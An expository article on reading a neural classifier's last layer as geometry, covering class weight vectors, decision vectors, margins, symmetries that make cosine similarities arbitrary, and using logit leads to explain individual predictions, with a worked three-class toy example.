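# Reading the final layer of a neural classifier as geometry: class weight vectors, decision vectors and angles

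## What the last two layers of a classifier compute

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. It consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes on the result. Nearly all the complexity is in the early layers, and the last step is simple arithmetic. The network stores one list of numbers for each class. It multiplies each entry in a class's list by the matching entry in another list that describes the input, then adds up the products. It predicts the class with the largest sum.

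A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction, and the sum of products is the dot product of two vectors, which depends on their lengths and the angle between them. So one can read the end of a classifier as geometry, with one arrow for the input and one for each class, whose lengths and angles determine the decision. Researchers use this reading to explain individual predictions, to flag inputs unlike the training data and to find out which classes a network treats as similar. People also draw wrong conclusions from it, often because they look at an angle and ignore the lengths.

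### From the input to a feature vector

The penultimate (second-to-last) layer outputs d numbers for each input, which together form the feature vector, h. In ResNet50, a standard image network, d is 2048; in Swin-T, a more recent design, it is 768. The final layer receives only h, so two photographs with the same h get the same prediction, however different they look.

A course at UT Austin introduces a neural classifier as an ordinary linear classifier whose input is the output of the network's first n−1 layers. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the early layers serve to arrange the inputs so that hyperplanes separate the classes cleanly. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space.

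Training rearranges the features as well as adjusting the final layer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows this with a small network that separates cats from automobiles using only 16 numbers in h. The book plots the feature vectors of test images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Before training, the two classes are mixed, and a point's nearest neighbour shares its class about 62% of the time. After training, the classes form two clumps, and the figure is 78%. The change is clear, though the percentages are rough because they were measured on the two-dimensional plot, which distorts distances.

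### From the feature vector to probabilities

The final layer holds one class weight vector w_c for each of the K classes, stacked as the rows of a matrix W, and usually one extra number per class, the bias b_c. The score of class c, its logit, is

z_c = w_c·h + b_c.

For ResNet50 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, W contains about two million of the network's roughly 25 million parameters.

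Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. The most important consequence for geometry is that log(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j, as *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) writes out. The odds between two classes therefore depend only on the difference between their logits. If one logit exceeds another by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, whatever the other classes' logits are. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same vector to every class weight vector does this for each input, so it can change the angles between those vectors without changing any prediction.

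During training each example comes with its correct class c, and the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is cross-entropy, −log p_c. In terms of logits it equals

log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_c)), summing over every class j other than c.

The loss falls whenever the correct class's logit rises relative to a wrong class's, and the wrong classes with the highest logits affect it most. Beggas points out that finite logits always leave some probability on the wrong classes, so the loss never reaches zero and has no minimum at finite logits. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its vectors longer.

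### Length and angle in one small example

For any two vectors the dot product also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them:

w·h = |w| |h| cos θ.

The factor |h| is the same for every class, so if we ignore biases, the ranking of the classes for a given input depends on |w_c| cos θ_c, which combines the length of w_c with its angle to h.

A classifier with three classes, two features and no biases illustrates the mixture. Let its class weight vectors be w_1 = (3, 0), w_2 = (1, 1) and w_3 = (−1, −1), and let an input have h = (1, 1).

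| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weight vector | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Its length | 3 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Its angle to h | 45° | 0° | 180° |
| Logit | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Probability after doubling h | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00004 |

The feature vector is identical to w_2, but class 1 still wins because w_1, which is 45° away, is more than twice as long as w_2. Class 2 would win if w_1 kept its direction but had a length below 2. Comparing only cosine similarities would wrongly predict class 2, whose weight vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with the feature vector.

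Doubling h to (2, 2) doubles every logit, to 6, 4 and −4. The order stays the same, and the probability of class 1 rises to about 0.88. Halving h lowers it to 0.59, and as h approaches zero, all three probabilities approach one third. If class 1 is the right answer, doubling the length of h cuts the cross-entropy from 0.32 to 0.13.

The toy example is more extreme than typical trained networks. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, in trained networks of several designs and on several datasets, the final layer's class weight vectors all have similar lengths and its biases tend to be small. If the lengths were exactly equal and there were no biases, the classifier would always pick the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with h. When the lengths are only similar, a modest difference in length can still decide between classes with close scores.

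### Decision vectors, boundaries and margins

A prediction is a comparison, so the difference between two class weight vectors is often more useful than either one alone. The decision vector for classes i and j is w_i − w_j. Its dot product with h, plus the difference of the biases, is the lead of class i over class j:

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j)·h + (b_i − b_j).

The two classes tie where this lead is zero. These points form a hyperplane, the boundary between i and j. Moving h along the boundary keeps the lead at zero, so the move has a dot product of zero with the decision vector. The decision vector is therefore perpendicular to the boundary.

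In the toy classifier, w_1 − w_2 = (2, −1). Its dot product with h is 1, which is class 1's score of 3 minus class 2's score of 2. The boundary is the line through the origin and the point (1, 2). At that point, both classes score 3.

How far is h from that line? *Linear Classifier Combination via Multiple Potential Functions* (2020) states the rule for a two-class linear classifier: if the vector perpendicular to the boundary has length 1, the absolute value of the score is the perpendicular distance. A decision vector seldom has length 1, so one divides by its length to get the margin:

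margin = (z_i − z_j) / |w_i − w_j|.

In this example, the distance from h to the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is 1/√5, or about 0.447. The nearest point on that boundary is (0.6, 1.2), where both classes score 1.8. Because the decision vectors differ in length, a larger logit lead doesn't always mean a larger margin, which is the distance to the boundary. Class 1 leads class 3 by 5 logits with a margin of 1.21, while class 2 leads class 3 by only 4 logits with a margin of 1.41. The distance from h to the edge of the winning region is the winner's smallest margin, in this case 0.447.

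These distances are between feature vectors. A margin of 0.447 does not determine how many pixels of the photograph would have to change, since that depends on all the earlier layers. Raw margins also can't be compared directly across networks, because multiplying every feature by ten and dividing W by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing the probabilities.

Decision vectors also turn up in training. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to h shows that the steepest way to reduce the loss is to move h in the direction

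Σ p_j (w_c − w_j), summing over the wrong classes j.

This is a sum of the decision vectors from each rival to the correct class, each weighted by that rival's current probability. If class 1 is correct in the toy, the sum is 0.27 times (2, −1) plus 0.005 times (4, 1), about (0.55, −0.26). This pushes h almost entirely away from class 2, the only rival with much probability. Training moves h only indirectly, by adjusting the earlier layers that produce it. In the final layer, a gradient step on the same loss moves w_1 towards h by an amount proportional to 1 − p_1, and moves each wrong class's vector away from h in proportion to that class's probability.

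### Cones without biases, polyhedra with them

The decision region of class i is the set of feature vectors for which i has the highest logit. Each rival class j limits the region to one side of a hyperplane, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. *Deep Feature Space* (Kansizoglou, Bampis and Gasteratos, 2020) concludes from this construction that every class region is convex, meaning that the straight line segment between any two feature vectors in a region stays in that region. With K classes there are K(K−1)/2 pairwise boundaries, which is 3 for the toy and 499,500 for ImageNet's thousand classes, although many of them may never form the edge of a region. In the toy, half of the line where classes 1 and 2 tie is not an edge, because class 3 scores higher there. At (−1, −2), for example, classes 1 and 2 both score −3 and class 3 scores 3.

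Without biases, each region is a cone, meaning that if it contains a point, it contains the whole ray from the origin through that point. This is because multiplying h by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. In two dimensions the cones are wedges. In the toy example, the wedges for classes 1, 2 and 3 span about 139°, 72° and 149°, with edges along (1, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −4). Rotating h can change the prediction. For example, it switches from class 1 to class 2 when h rotates from 45° past about 63°, the direction of (1, 2).

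Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. No entry of h can then be negative, so real inputs may not reach every part of a cone. Kansizoglou and colleagues restrict each class's region to the part without negative entries. If the toy classifier had a ReLU, it could never predict class 3, because that class's wedge does not reach into the quadrant where both entries are zero or positive.

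With a bias, the rule about stretching no longer holds, and the length of h affects the choice of class as well as the confidence in it. If class 3 in the toy example has a bias of 1, class 1 still wins at h = (1, 1), with a logit of 3 against 2 and −1. When h shrinks to (0.2, 0.2), classes 1 and 3 tie at 0.6, and if h shrinks further, class 3 wins. With three classes in two dimensions, the regions are still wedges, but their common tip has moved from the origin to (1/6, 1/3), where all three logits equal 0.5. Once K is greater than d + 1, there is generally no point where all the logits tie, and the regions become general polyhedra, some of which may be closed on all sides.

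Park, Kim and Lee (2024) describe such a closed region in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*. They had a ResNet50 classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, through a layer of only two units. Most classes formed wedges, but one had a roughly round region near the origin and a much larger bias than the rest. When they recomputed the logits without biases, all of that class's correct predictions changed.

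In networks of normal width they found little of this. Their test moves a correctly classified feature vector to the origin in 100 equal steps and records the first step at which the prediction goes wrong. For a perfect cone with its tip at the origin, that happens only at the end. Across four network designs and three datasets, the average was at least 98 in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was DeiT-T, a small transformer, which averaged 90 on ImageNet. Since the final layer is linear, the test measures how large the biases are relative to the lead that the weights provide. A switch at step 90 means that the difference in biases is about a tenth of that lead. In the baseline ResNet50, the ImageNet biases averaged 0.009 in absolute value, and removing them changed on average 0.05% of a class's correct predictions. The biases do matter for some classes, and the largest changes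 were 10% of correct predictions for one class in that network and 29% for one class in EfficientNet-B1, another image network. So the cone is a good first approximation for wide image classifiers, but it is worth taking a minute to check the biases of the relevant classes before relying on it.

Kansizoglou and colleagues append a 1 to every feature vector and the bias b_c to every class weight vector, so that each logit is a pure dot product in d + 1 dimensions and the class regions there are exact cones. They conclude that the orientation of a feature vector alone determines its class. This is correct for the extended vector, but its last entry is always 1, so no input can move it along a ray from the origin, and lengthening the original h also changes the direction of the extended vector. They also describe the winning class's softmax output as "proportional" to the length of the feature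 vector, which is too strong as worded. The output rises with length but levels off at 1. In the toy example, doubling h raises it from 0.73 to 0.88.

### Where the picture comes from, and its names

The geometry is that of linear classifiers, which are older than deep networks. *Dive into Deep Learning* builds a linear classifier without training to separate tiny pictures of t-shirts from pictures of trousers. It averages the pictures in each class, uses the vector between the two averages to define the boundary, and sets a threshold by eye. The resulting classifier works reasonably well.

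With deep learning, the features began to change during training along with the class weight vectors. In *Geometric Interpretation of a CNN's Last Layer*, de la Calle, Aller and colleagues (2019) tracked both during training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They called the features "image embedding vectors" and the class weight vectors "classification vectors". Their concern was that runs with identical settings give different results because the weights start out random. They tested a deliberately unbalanced version of MNIST, in which some classes had very few examples. Choosing the starting directions of the classification vectors deliberately reduced the variability between runs by 12% and gave accuracies 18% higher on average.

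Kansizoglou and colleagues study the same space because engineers often discard the final layer and reuse h as the input to another system, such as one that combines a face and a voice to recognise an emotion. They argue that training with softmax leaves the features of new inputs in a different angular arrangement from those of the training data, so a second system trained on the same examples learns an arrangement that doesn't hold for new inputs. To detect this, they compare training and test data on two quantities. The first is the cosine distance between each class's average direction and that of the nearest other class. The second is the spread within a class relative to that distance.

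Terminology varies between papers, sometimes in ways that can mislead. Kansizoglou and colleagues call decision vectors "differential vectors". *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses "decision vector" for the list of all K logits of one input and calls w_c a "classifier vector". It also subtracts the bias, where most authors add it. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) counts softmax as a separate layer, so its "penultimate" layer is the layer of logits. Some writers use "margin" for the plain difference between two logits. From here on, a decision vector is always w_i − w_j, a margin is a distance, and the penultimate layer is the one that outputs h.

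## Removing what is arbitrary before measuring an angle

Different arrangements of class weight vectors can produce the same predictions. In the toy classifier, w_1 and w_2 are 45° apart, but another classifier can give every input the same probabilities with those two vectors at 90° or pointing in opposite directions. Because the angle can change this freely without affecting the predictions, it is no evidence about them. Anyone measuring an angle therefore has to know which changes preserve the predictions and then decide what to hold fixed.

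### Four changes that leave every probability the same

Adding one vector v to every class weight vector changes every logit by the same amount, v·h, which cancels in softmax. The shift also cancels in the decision vectors, since (w_i + v) − (w_j + v) = w_i − w_j, so every boundary and margin is unchanged. But the lengths of the class weight vectors change, and so do their angles to each other and to h.

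By contrast, multiplying every feature vector by a positive number s and dividing W by s leaves every logit and angle unchanged, but divides the decision vectors by s and multiplies the margins by s.

Scaling is a special case of a more general transformation. For any invertible d × d matrix A, replacing h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged, because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh. Each class weight vector w_c, however, becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw_c. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, but most other matrices stretch or shear the space, which changes angles, lengths and margins. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) calls this freedom to choose A a gauge freedom, the physics term for a choice of coordinates with no observable effect.

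The last change affects only h. It adds a vector n that has the same dot product with every class weight vector, which shifts all logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such vectors are perpendicular to every decision vector, and together they form the unseen subspace. K classes have at most K − 1 linearly independent decision vectors, so the unseen subspace has at least d − K + 1 dimensions. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, that is at least 1,049 of the 2,048 dimensions. The toy example has no unseen dimensions because its decision vectors span the whole plane.

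| Change | Angles | Lengths | Decision vectors | Margins | Logit differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add v to every w_c | Change | Change for w_c, not for h | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply h by s, divide W by s | Same | h: times s; w_c: divided by s | Same direction, length divided by s | Times s | Same |
| Replace h by Ah, W by WA⁻¹ | Change, unless A is a rotation or reflection, with or without scaling | Change, unless A is a rotation or reflection | Multiplied by (A⁻¹)ᵀ | Change, unless A is a rotation or reflection | Same |
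| Add an unseen n to h | Same between class weight vectors, change between them and h | Change for h, not for w_c | Same | Same | Same |

In the toy example, the average class weight vector is (1, 0), and centring subtracts it from each of the three vectors. The matrix A = diag(1, 2) doubles the second entry of h and halves the second entry of each class weight vector.

| | As given | Centred | As given, then A | Centred, then A |
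|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| w_2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| w_3 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |
| h | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Angle from w_1 to w_2 | 45° | 90° | 27° | 90° |
| Angle from w_1 to w_3 | 135° | 153° | 153° | 166° |
| Angle from h to w_1 | 45° | 45° | 63° | 63° |
| Angle from h to w_2 | 0° | 45° | 37° | 27° |
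| Logits | 3, 2, −2 | 2, 1, −3 | 3, 2, −2 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Margin of class 1 over class 2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.485 | 0.485 |

All four columns describe the same classifier and give the same probabilities. In the first column, h points in exactly the same direction as w_2. After centring, h is at 45° to both w_1 and w_2, and the classifier predicts class 1 because w_1 is twice as long as w_2.

Centring the class weights does not remove the component of h in the unseen subspace. Suppose the toy example had a third unit with a weight of 1 for every class. Raising that unit from 0 to 10 changes the logits from 3, 2 and −2 to 13, 12 and 8, which give the same probabilities. Centring sets the three extra weights to zero, but h still contains the 10, so the angle between h and the centred w_2 increases from 45° to 84°. The loss does not keep such components small. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete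 or Sparse*, prove for an idealised classifier that even at the lowest possible loss, the part of h that has no effect on the logits can be any function of the input.

### Shifting any two classes to a cosine of 1 or −1

If the class weight vectors are drawn as arrows from the origin, adding v to all of them is equivalent to moving the origin while the tips stay in place. Two arrows point in opposite directions if the origin moves to a point on the segment between their tips, and in the same direction if it moves to a point on the same line but outside that segment.

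Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* that adding the same vector v to every class weight vector can make the cosine between any two distinct ones, a and b, either −1 or 1 without changing the classifier's probabilities. The shift v = −(a + b)/2 turns them into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, whose cosine is −1. The shift v = −a + (b − a)/2 turns them into (b − a)/2 and 3(b − a)/2, whose cosine is 1. In Nielsen's example, which has five classes and two features, the first two class weight vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to all five turns these two into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead turns them into (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), with a cosine of 1.

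Nielsen concludes that nobody should use these cosines to explain a model's probabilities. That seems right for raw class weight vectors. Centring answers Nielsen's argument, because adding any v leaves the centred vectors unchanged. However, centred cosines can still be misleading about which classes compete (see "Judging which classes the network treats as similar").

Centring also depends on an arbitrary choice of which classes to include. If we drop class 3 from the toy example, the odds between classes 1 and 2 stay the same for every input, but the average of the remaining two vectors becomes (2, 0.5), and the centred vectors become (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Their cosine changes from 0 to −1. With only two classes, it is always −1. A centred cosine compares two classes relative to the average of a particular list, so adding classes to that list can change it.

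*Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that when training follows the gradient in very small steps, the sum of parameters with this kind of shift freedom never changes. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) locates the freedom in the parameters just before a softmax. In the final layer, a gradient step moves the correct class's weight vector towards h and the wrong classes' vectors away from it. These moves add up to zero because 1 − p_c is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, so the common component, which is the average class weight vector, keeps its random starting value. The average of 1,000 independent random vectors is only about 3% as long as a typical one of them, so centring should make little difference after plain gradient descent from such a start.

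Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the leftover further. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, about 37% of it remains after 100,000 steps. But the widely used optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so the moves no longer add up to zero and a common component can build up. Comparing the length of the average vector with the typical length of w_c shows whether this has happened.

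### Whether the list is complete

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) settles this for models without biases. Two such models give the same probabilities for every input exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their feature vectors and decision vectors that affect the logits. The other parts are free, so the list also includes any component of a decision vector that is perpendicular to every feature vector that occurs. For example, if a unit outputs zero for every input, its weights in the final layer can be anything.

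*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already treated the case where nothing is unseen, for which the core of the proof is short. Suppose two networks with the same d give identical probabilities, and write the second network's vectors with a prime. Their log odds agree, so (w_i − w_j)·h = (w′_i − w′_j)·h′ for every input and every pair of classes. Let the columns of a matrix L be d linearly independent decision vectors from the first network, which requires more classes than units, and let the columns of L′ be the matching vectors from the second. Then Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′, so h = (L⁻¹)ᵀL′ᵀh′. One fixed matrix therefore converts all the second network's feature vectors into the first's, and it is invertible if the first network's feature vectors span the space.

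Marconato and colleagues also show that the predictions determine whether two decision vectors are parallel. Ignoring components that have no effect, the vectors are parallel exactly when the log odds of one pair of classes are a fixed multiple of the log odds of the other pair for every input. Their example is a language model in which the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest". The predictions don't determine an angle of 60° between two decision vectors, since a suitable A can turn it into 30°.

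All this assumes that the probabilities agree exactly, which never happens between two training runs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that near agreement does not guarantee similar features. They measure agreement by the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one set of probabilities is from another. Their construction takes a classifier with long class weight vectors, reassigns those vectors among the classes, and moves each cluster of features along with its class. The most probable class keeps nearly all the probability, so the divergence is tiny, but different classes are now neighbours, and no linear map connects the old features to the new. They also found substantially dissimilar features in networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

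*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the centred logits of two models are close on average, their features are close to a linear map of each other. A small KL divergence between the models' predictions is a weaker condition, and it implies close logits only if no probability is tiny. If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 1,000 classes, τ cannot exceed 0.001, so that factor is at least 190,000. Two networks with the same accuracy and similar confidence can thus arrange their classes quite differently.

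### How far the angles move in trained networks

Cain inserted invertible matrices into trained networks, compensated for them in the final layer, and compared the angles between feature vectors before and after. In a small network for handwritten digits, the logits changed by at most 0.000015 and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two inputs' feature vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it changed by 0.05 on average.

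The lists of nearest neighbours also changed. Cain compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after by their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so the proportion of neighbours that changed is closer to 16% than to the roughly 28% Cain infers. The effect grows as the stretch becomes more uneven. When the matrix stretched one direction of the CIFAR-10 features 20 times as much as another, 37% of inputs got a new nearest neighbour.

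Cain chose these matrices by hand. The experiments show that the predictions don't determine the angles, but not that training would produce such a stretch.

### How training narrows the choice

The best-known warning about cosine similarity comes from recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. These vectors correspond to h and w_c. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two penalties on large values during training. If the penalty applies only to the matrix product that determines the predictions, stretching a coordinate in one set of vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in the other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. One extreme solution that this permits gives every pair of different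 items a cosine of exactly 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, reasonable rescalings of a single trained model gave very different tables of cosines.

If the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, rotation is the only arbitrary choice left, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues compare this penalty to weight decay, but leave open whether the unique cosines are also the best measure of similarity.

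*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and measurement. Keeping the vectors at length 1 during training rules out most stretches, because they would change those lengths. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after ordinary training doesn't help, because an arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

The reply is largely right, and completely right about the common shift. For vectors of length 1, |w_i − w_j|² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Bouhsine uses this identity to show that cosines and distances rank neighbours identically. It also means a common shift cannot change a cosine as long as all the lengths stay at 1, because the shift does not change w_i − w_j.

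One of Bouhsine's propositions states that no unequal stretch of the coordinates can keep all the vectors at length 1. This is false, because a gain in one coordinate can offset a loss in another. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both keep length 1 under the stretch diag(√1.5, √0.5), while the angle between them falls from 90° to 60°. Such cases become rare with many vectors, because each vector adds an equation that the stretch must satisfy. In d dimensions, d equations are generally enough to rule out every unequal stretch of the coordinates. Ruling out all invertible matrices except rotations and reflections takes d(d + 1)/2 equations, or about 2.1 million for d = 2048, but a thousand class weight vectors give only a thousand. Normalising the feature vectors as well provides most of the missing equations, since every possible input then adds one.

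Most classifiers have no such constraint, but their design still favours some coordinates. If the penultimate layer ends in a ReLU, changing the earlier layers' weights can replace h with Ah only if multiplying by A after the ReLU equals multiplying by some matrix before it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) derives which matrices qualify, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) summarises them as those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. The toy's diag(1, 2) qualifies, but a rotation by 30° does not, because it would make some activations negative. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that reordering and rescaling are also the only options for GELU and the sigmoid, two common alternatives to ReLU.

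Weight decay then restricts the unequal rescaling that a ReLU permits. Doubling a unit's output and halving its outgoing weights raises the penalty on the incoming weights and lowers it on the outgoing ones, and only one ratio of their sizes minimises the total. "Why training produces a regular simplex, and when it does not" works out the corresponding minimum for the whole final layer. Weight decay permits rotations, but a ReLU excludes them, so what remains is mostly reordering of the units, which changes no angle.

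Zhou and Klindt ask when single units are meaningful. They assume that the data are generated from hidden non-negative variables and that the network has as many units as there are variables. Among the lowest-loss classifiers with non-negative features, the one whose features have the smallest average squared length has one unit per variable. In their simulations, every network recovered the variables up to a linear map, but units matched single variables only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the network used a ReLU. This match developed slowly, though weight decay sped it up. Real networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the result makes it plausible that the coordinates of a trained ReLU network are not arbitrary, and that ordinary cosines in such a network reflect something about the data.

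### Centre, handle the bias, choose an inner product

The first step is centring, which means subtracting the average class weight vector from every w_c and the average bias from every b_c, and recording the list of classes. If training held the class weight vectors at length 1, their raw cosines are already well defined, and centring would replace them with a different quantity.

Next, if all the logits tie at some feature vector o, measuring features from it, as h − o, removes the biases. In the toy with a bias of 1 on class 3, o is (1/6, 1/3), where the three wedges meet. *ViM* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, moves the origin in much the same way, to −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. A point where all the logits tie generally exists for ResNet50 on ImageNet but not for Swin-T, which has more than d + 1 classes. When there is no such point, it is better to keep b_i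 − b_j as a separate term in each logit lead and report its size.

The last choice is the inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Weight decay and ReLU units give some reason to use the ordinary dot product within a single trained network, but other inner products are possible, and readers need to know that using the dot product is a choice.

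For feature vectors, Beggas derives an alternative from the logits. Let Π be the centring projector, the K × K matrix that subtracts the average of K numbers from each of them. The centred logits are then ΠWh, and their squared length is

hᵀMh, with M = WᵀΠW.

In the toy example, M has rows (8, 2) and (2, 2), so hᵀMh = 8h_1² + 4h_1h_2 + 2h_2². For h = (1, 1) this is 14, which equals the sum of the squared centred logits, 2² + 1² + (−3)². It also equals the sum of the squared logit differences over all pairs of classes, divided by K, which here is (1² + 5² + 4²)/3.

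All feature vectors with hᵀMh = 14 lie on an ellipse. Its short half-axis has length 1.28 and points 17° above the horizontal. Its long half-axis is perpendicular to the short one and has length 3.17, so a feature vector along the long axis has to be about two and a half times as long as one along the short axis to spread the logits equally far. The form M also redefines angles. The feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are ordinarily at 90°, but the centred logits they produce, (2, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −1), are at 60°. None of the four changes affects this 60°, provided that M changes along with W. If there is an unseen direction, hᵀMh is zero along it, and the ellipse becomes an infinitely long cylinder. A drawback of M is that it counts every pair of classes equally, so in a model with 1,000 classes, differences among hundreds of improbable classes can outweigh the difference between the top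 two.

Class weight vectors need a different rule, and a rule can be unaffected by A but still uninformative. The natural counterpart of M is its inverse. In the toy, the inverse gives every pair of centred class weight vectors a cosine of −1/2, the value for a regular simplex. It would do the same for any three class weight vectors in the plane that don't lie on one line. More generally, whenever K is at most d + 1 and the decision vectors span K − 1 dimensions, this rule gives every classifier the cosines of a regular simplex. It becomes informative only with more classes, as in language models, where it underlies the causal inner product (see "Applying the reading to language models").

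Cain suggests whitening, which means choosing A so that the features vary equally in all directions across a dataset. If we subtract the average feature vector first, the cosine between two centred class weight vectors in whitened coordinates equals the correlation between their centred logits across that dataset. This correlation is easy to interpret, and none of the four changes affects it. However, it depends on the dataset, and whitening can itself stretch the features drastically. In Cain's digits network, the variances before whitening ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the direction with the most.

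## Explaining one decision with a decision vector

None of the four changes in the previous section affects the lead of one class over another, so the lead is a good starting point for explaining a single prediction, provided the question names both classes, as in "Why class i and not class j?" The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the rival class j. This is usually the runner-up, or the correct class if the network made a mistake.
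2. Compute the decision vector u = w_i − w_j.
3. Compute the lead, u·h + (b_i − b_j), and divide it by |u| to get the margin.
4. Split the lead into one product per unit, u_k h_k, and keep the difference in biases as a separate term.
5. Take the units with the largest products and find out which inputs activate them.

In the toy classifier, with h = (1, 1), the classifier picks class 1, and class 2 is the runner-up. The decision vector is (2, −1), the lead is 1 and the margin is 0.447. Unit 1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the lead and unit 2 contributes −1 × 1 = −1, so unit 1 raises the score of class 1 relative to class 2 and unit 2 lowers it.

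For ResNet50 the same split has 2,048 terms, many of which cancel. An explanation that lists only five units should therefore also give the sum of the remaining terms. It should rank units by their products, which depend on this input, rather than by their weights, because a unit with a large weight may not carry information about the class (see "Comparing a class weight vector with the direction of the class's data").

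### Why a single logit answers a different question

It is tempting to skip the rival and split the winning logit alone. In the toy example this hides unit 2 completely:

| Quantity | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lead of class 1 over class 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Lead of class 1 over class 3 | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 2 counts against class 1 when the rival is class 2 and for it when the rival is class 3. The way a single logit is divided among units is also arbitrary, because adding (0, 5) to every class weight vector would raise unit 2's contribution to class 1's logit from 0 to 5 without changing any probability.

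*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* shows the same effect in photographs. Its method replaces a small patch with samples that fit the surroundings, records how much a score changes, and repeats this across the image. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes of AlexNet, an early image network, were each a kind of elephant. The maps for their three logits looked alike because similar features identify any elephant. The maps for the softmax probabilities differed and showed that the network used the ears to tell the three classes apart.

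A softmax probability compares a class with all its rivals at once. The log odds of class c against everything else are z_c − log Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over the other classes. In the toy this is 0.98 for class 1, almost the same as its lead of 1 over class 2, because class 3 adds little to the sum. When a class has two strong rivals, the log odds combine two comparisons that may have different explanations. In another of the paper's examples, GoogLeNet correctly recognises a cockatoo from its face, while parts of the bird's body count against the prediction, most likely because they resemble the runner-up, a white wolf. A decision vector for cockatoo and white wolf would isolate that comparison.

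### The same lead, split differently

The split into 2 and −1 depends on the axes. If we rotate the toy's axes by 45°, so that one points along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), the feature vector becomes (1.41, 0) and the decision vector becomes (0.71, 2.12). Multiplying them component by component gives 1 and 0. The lead is still 1, but neither component now counts against class 1. The lead is a fact about the network, but a claim such as "unit 2 favours class 2" also requires a reason to prefer the original axes.

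There is such a reason in a network with ReLU units. As the previous section explained, a ReLU permits only reordering and positive rescaling of the units, and neither affects the products. For example, if a unit's activation doubles and its final-layer weights halve, u_k h_k stays the same. The same rescaling can change margins, so per-unit products are better defined than margins in this respect.

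The products also depend on the baseline from which we measure the activations. Multiplying by h_k uses zero as the baseline, which is natural when zero means that the unit is off. But a unit that outputs 1 for every input acts like a bias, so we learn nothing specific to this input from its product.

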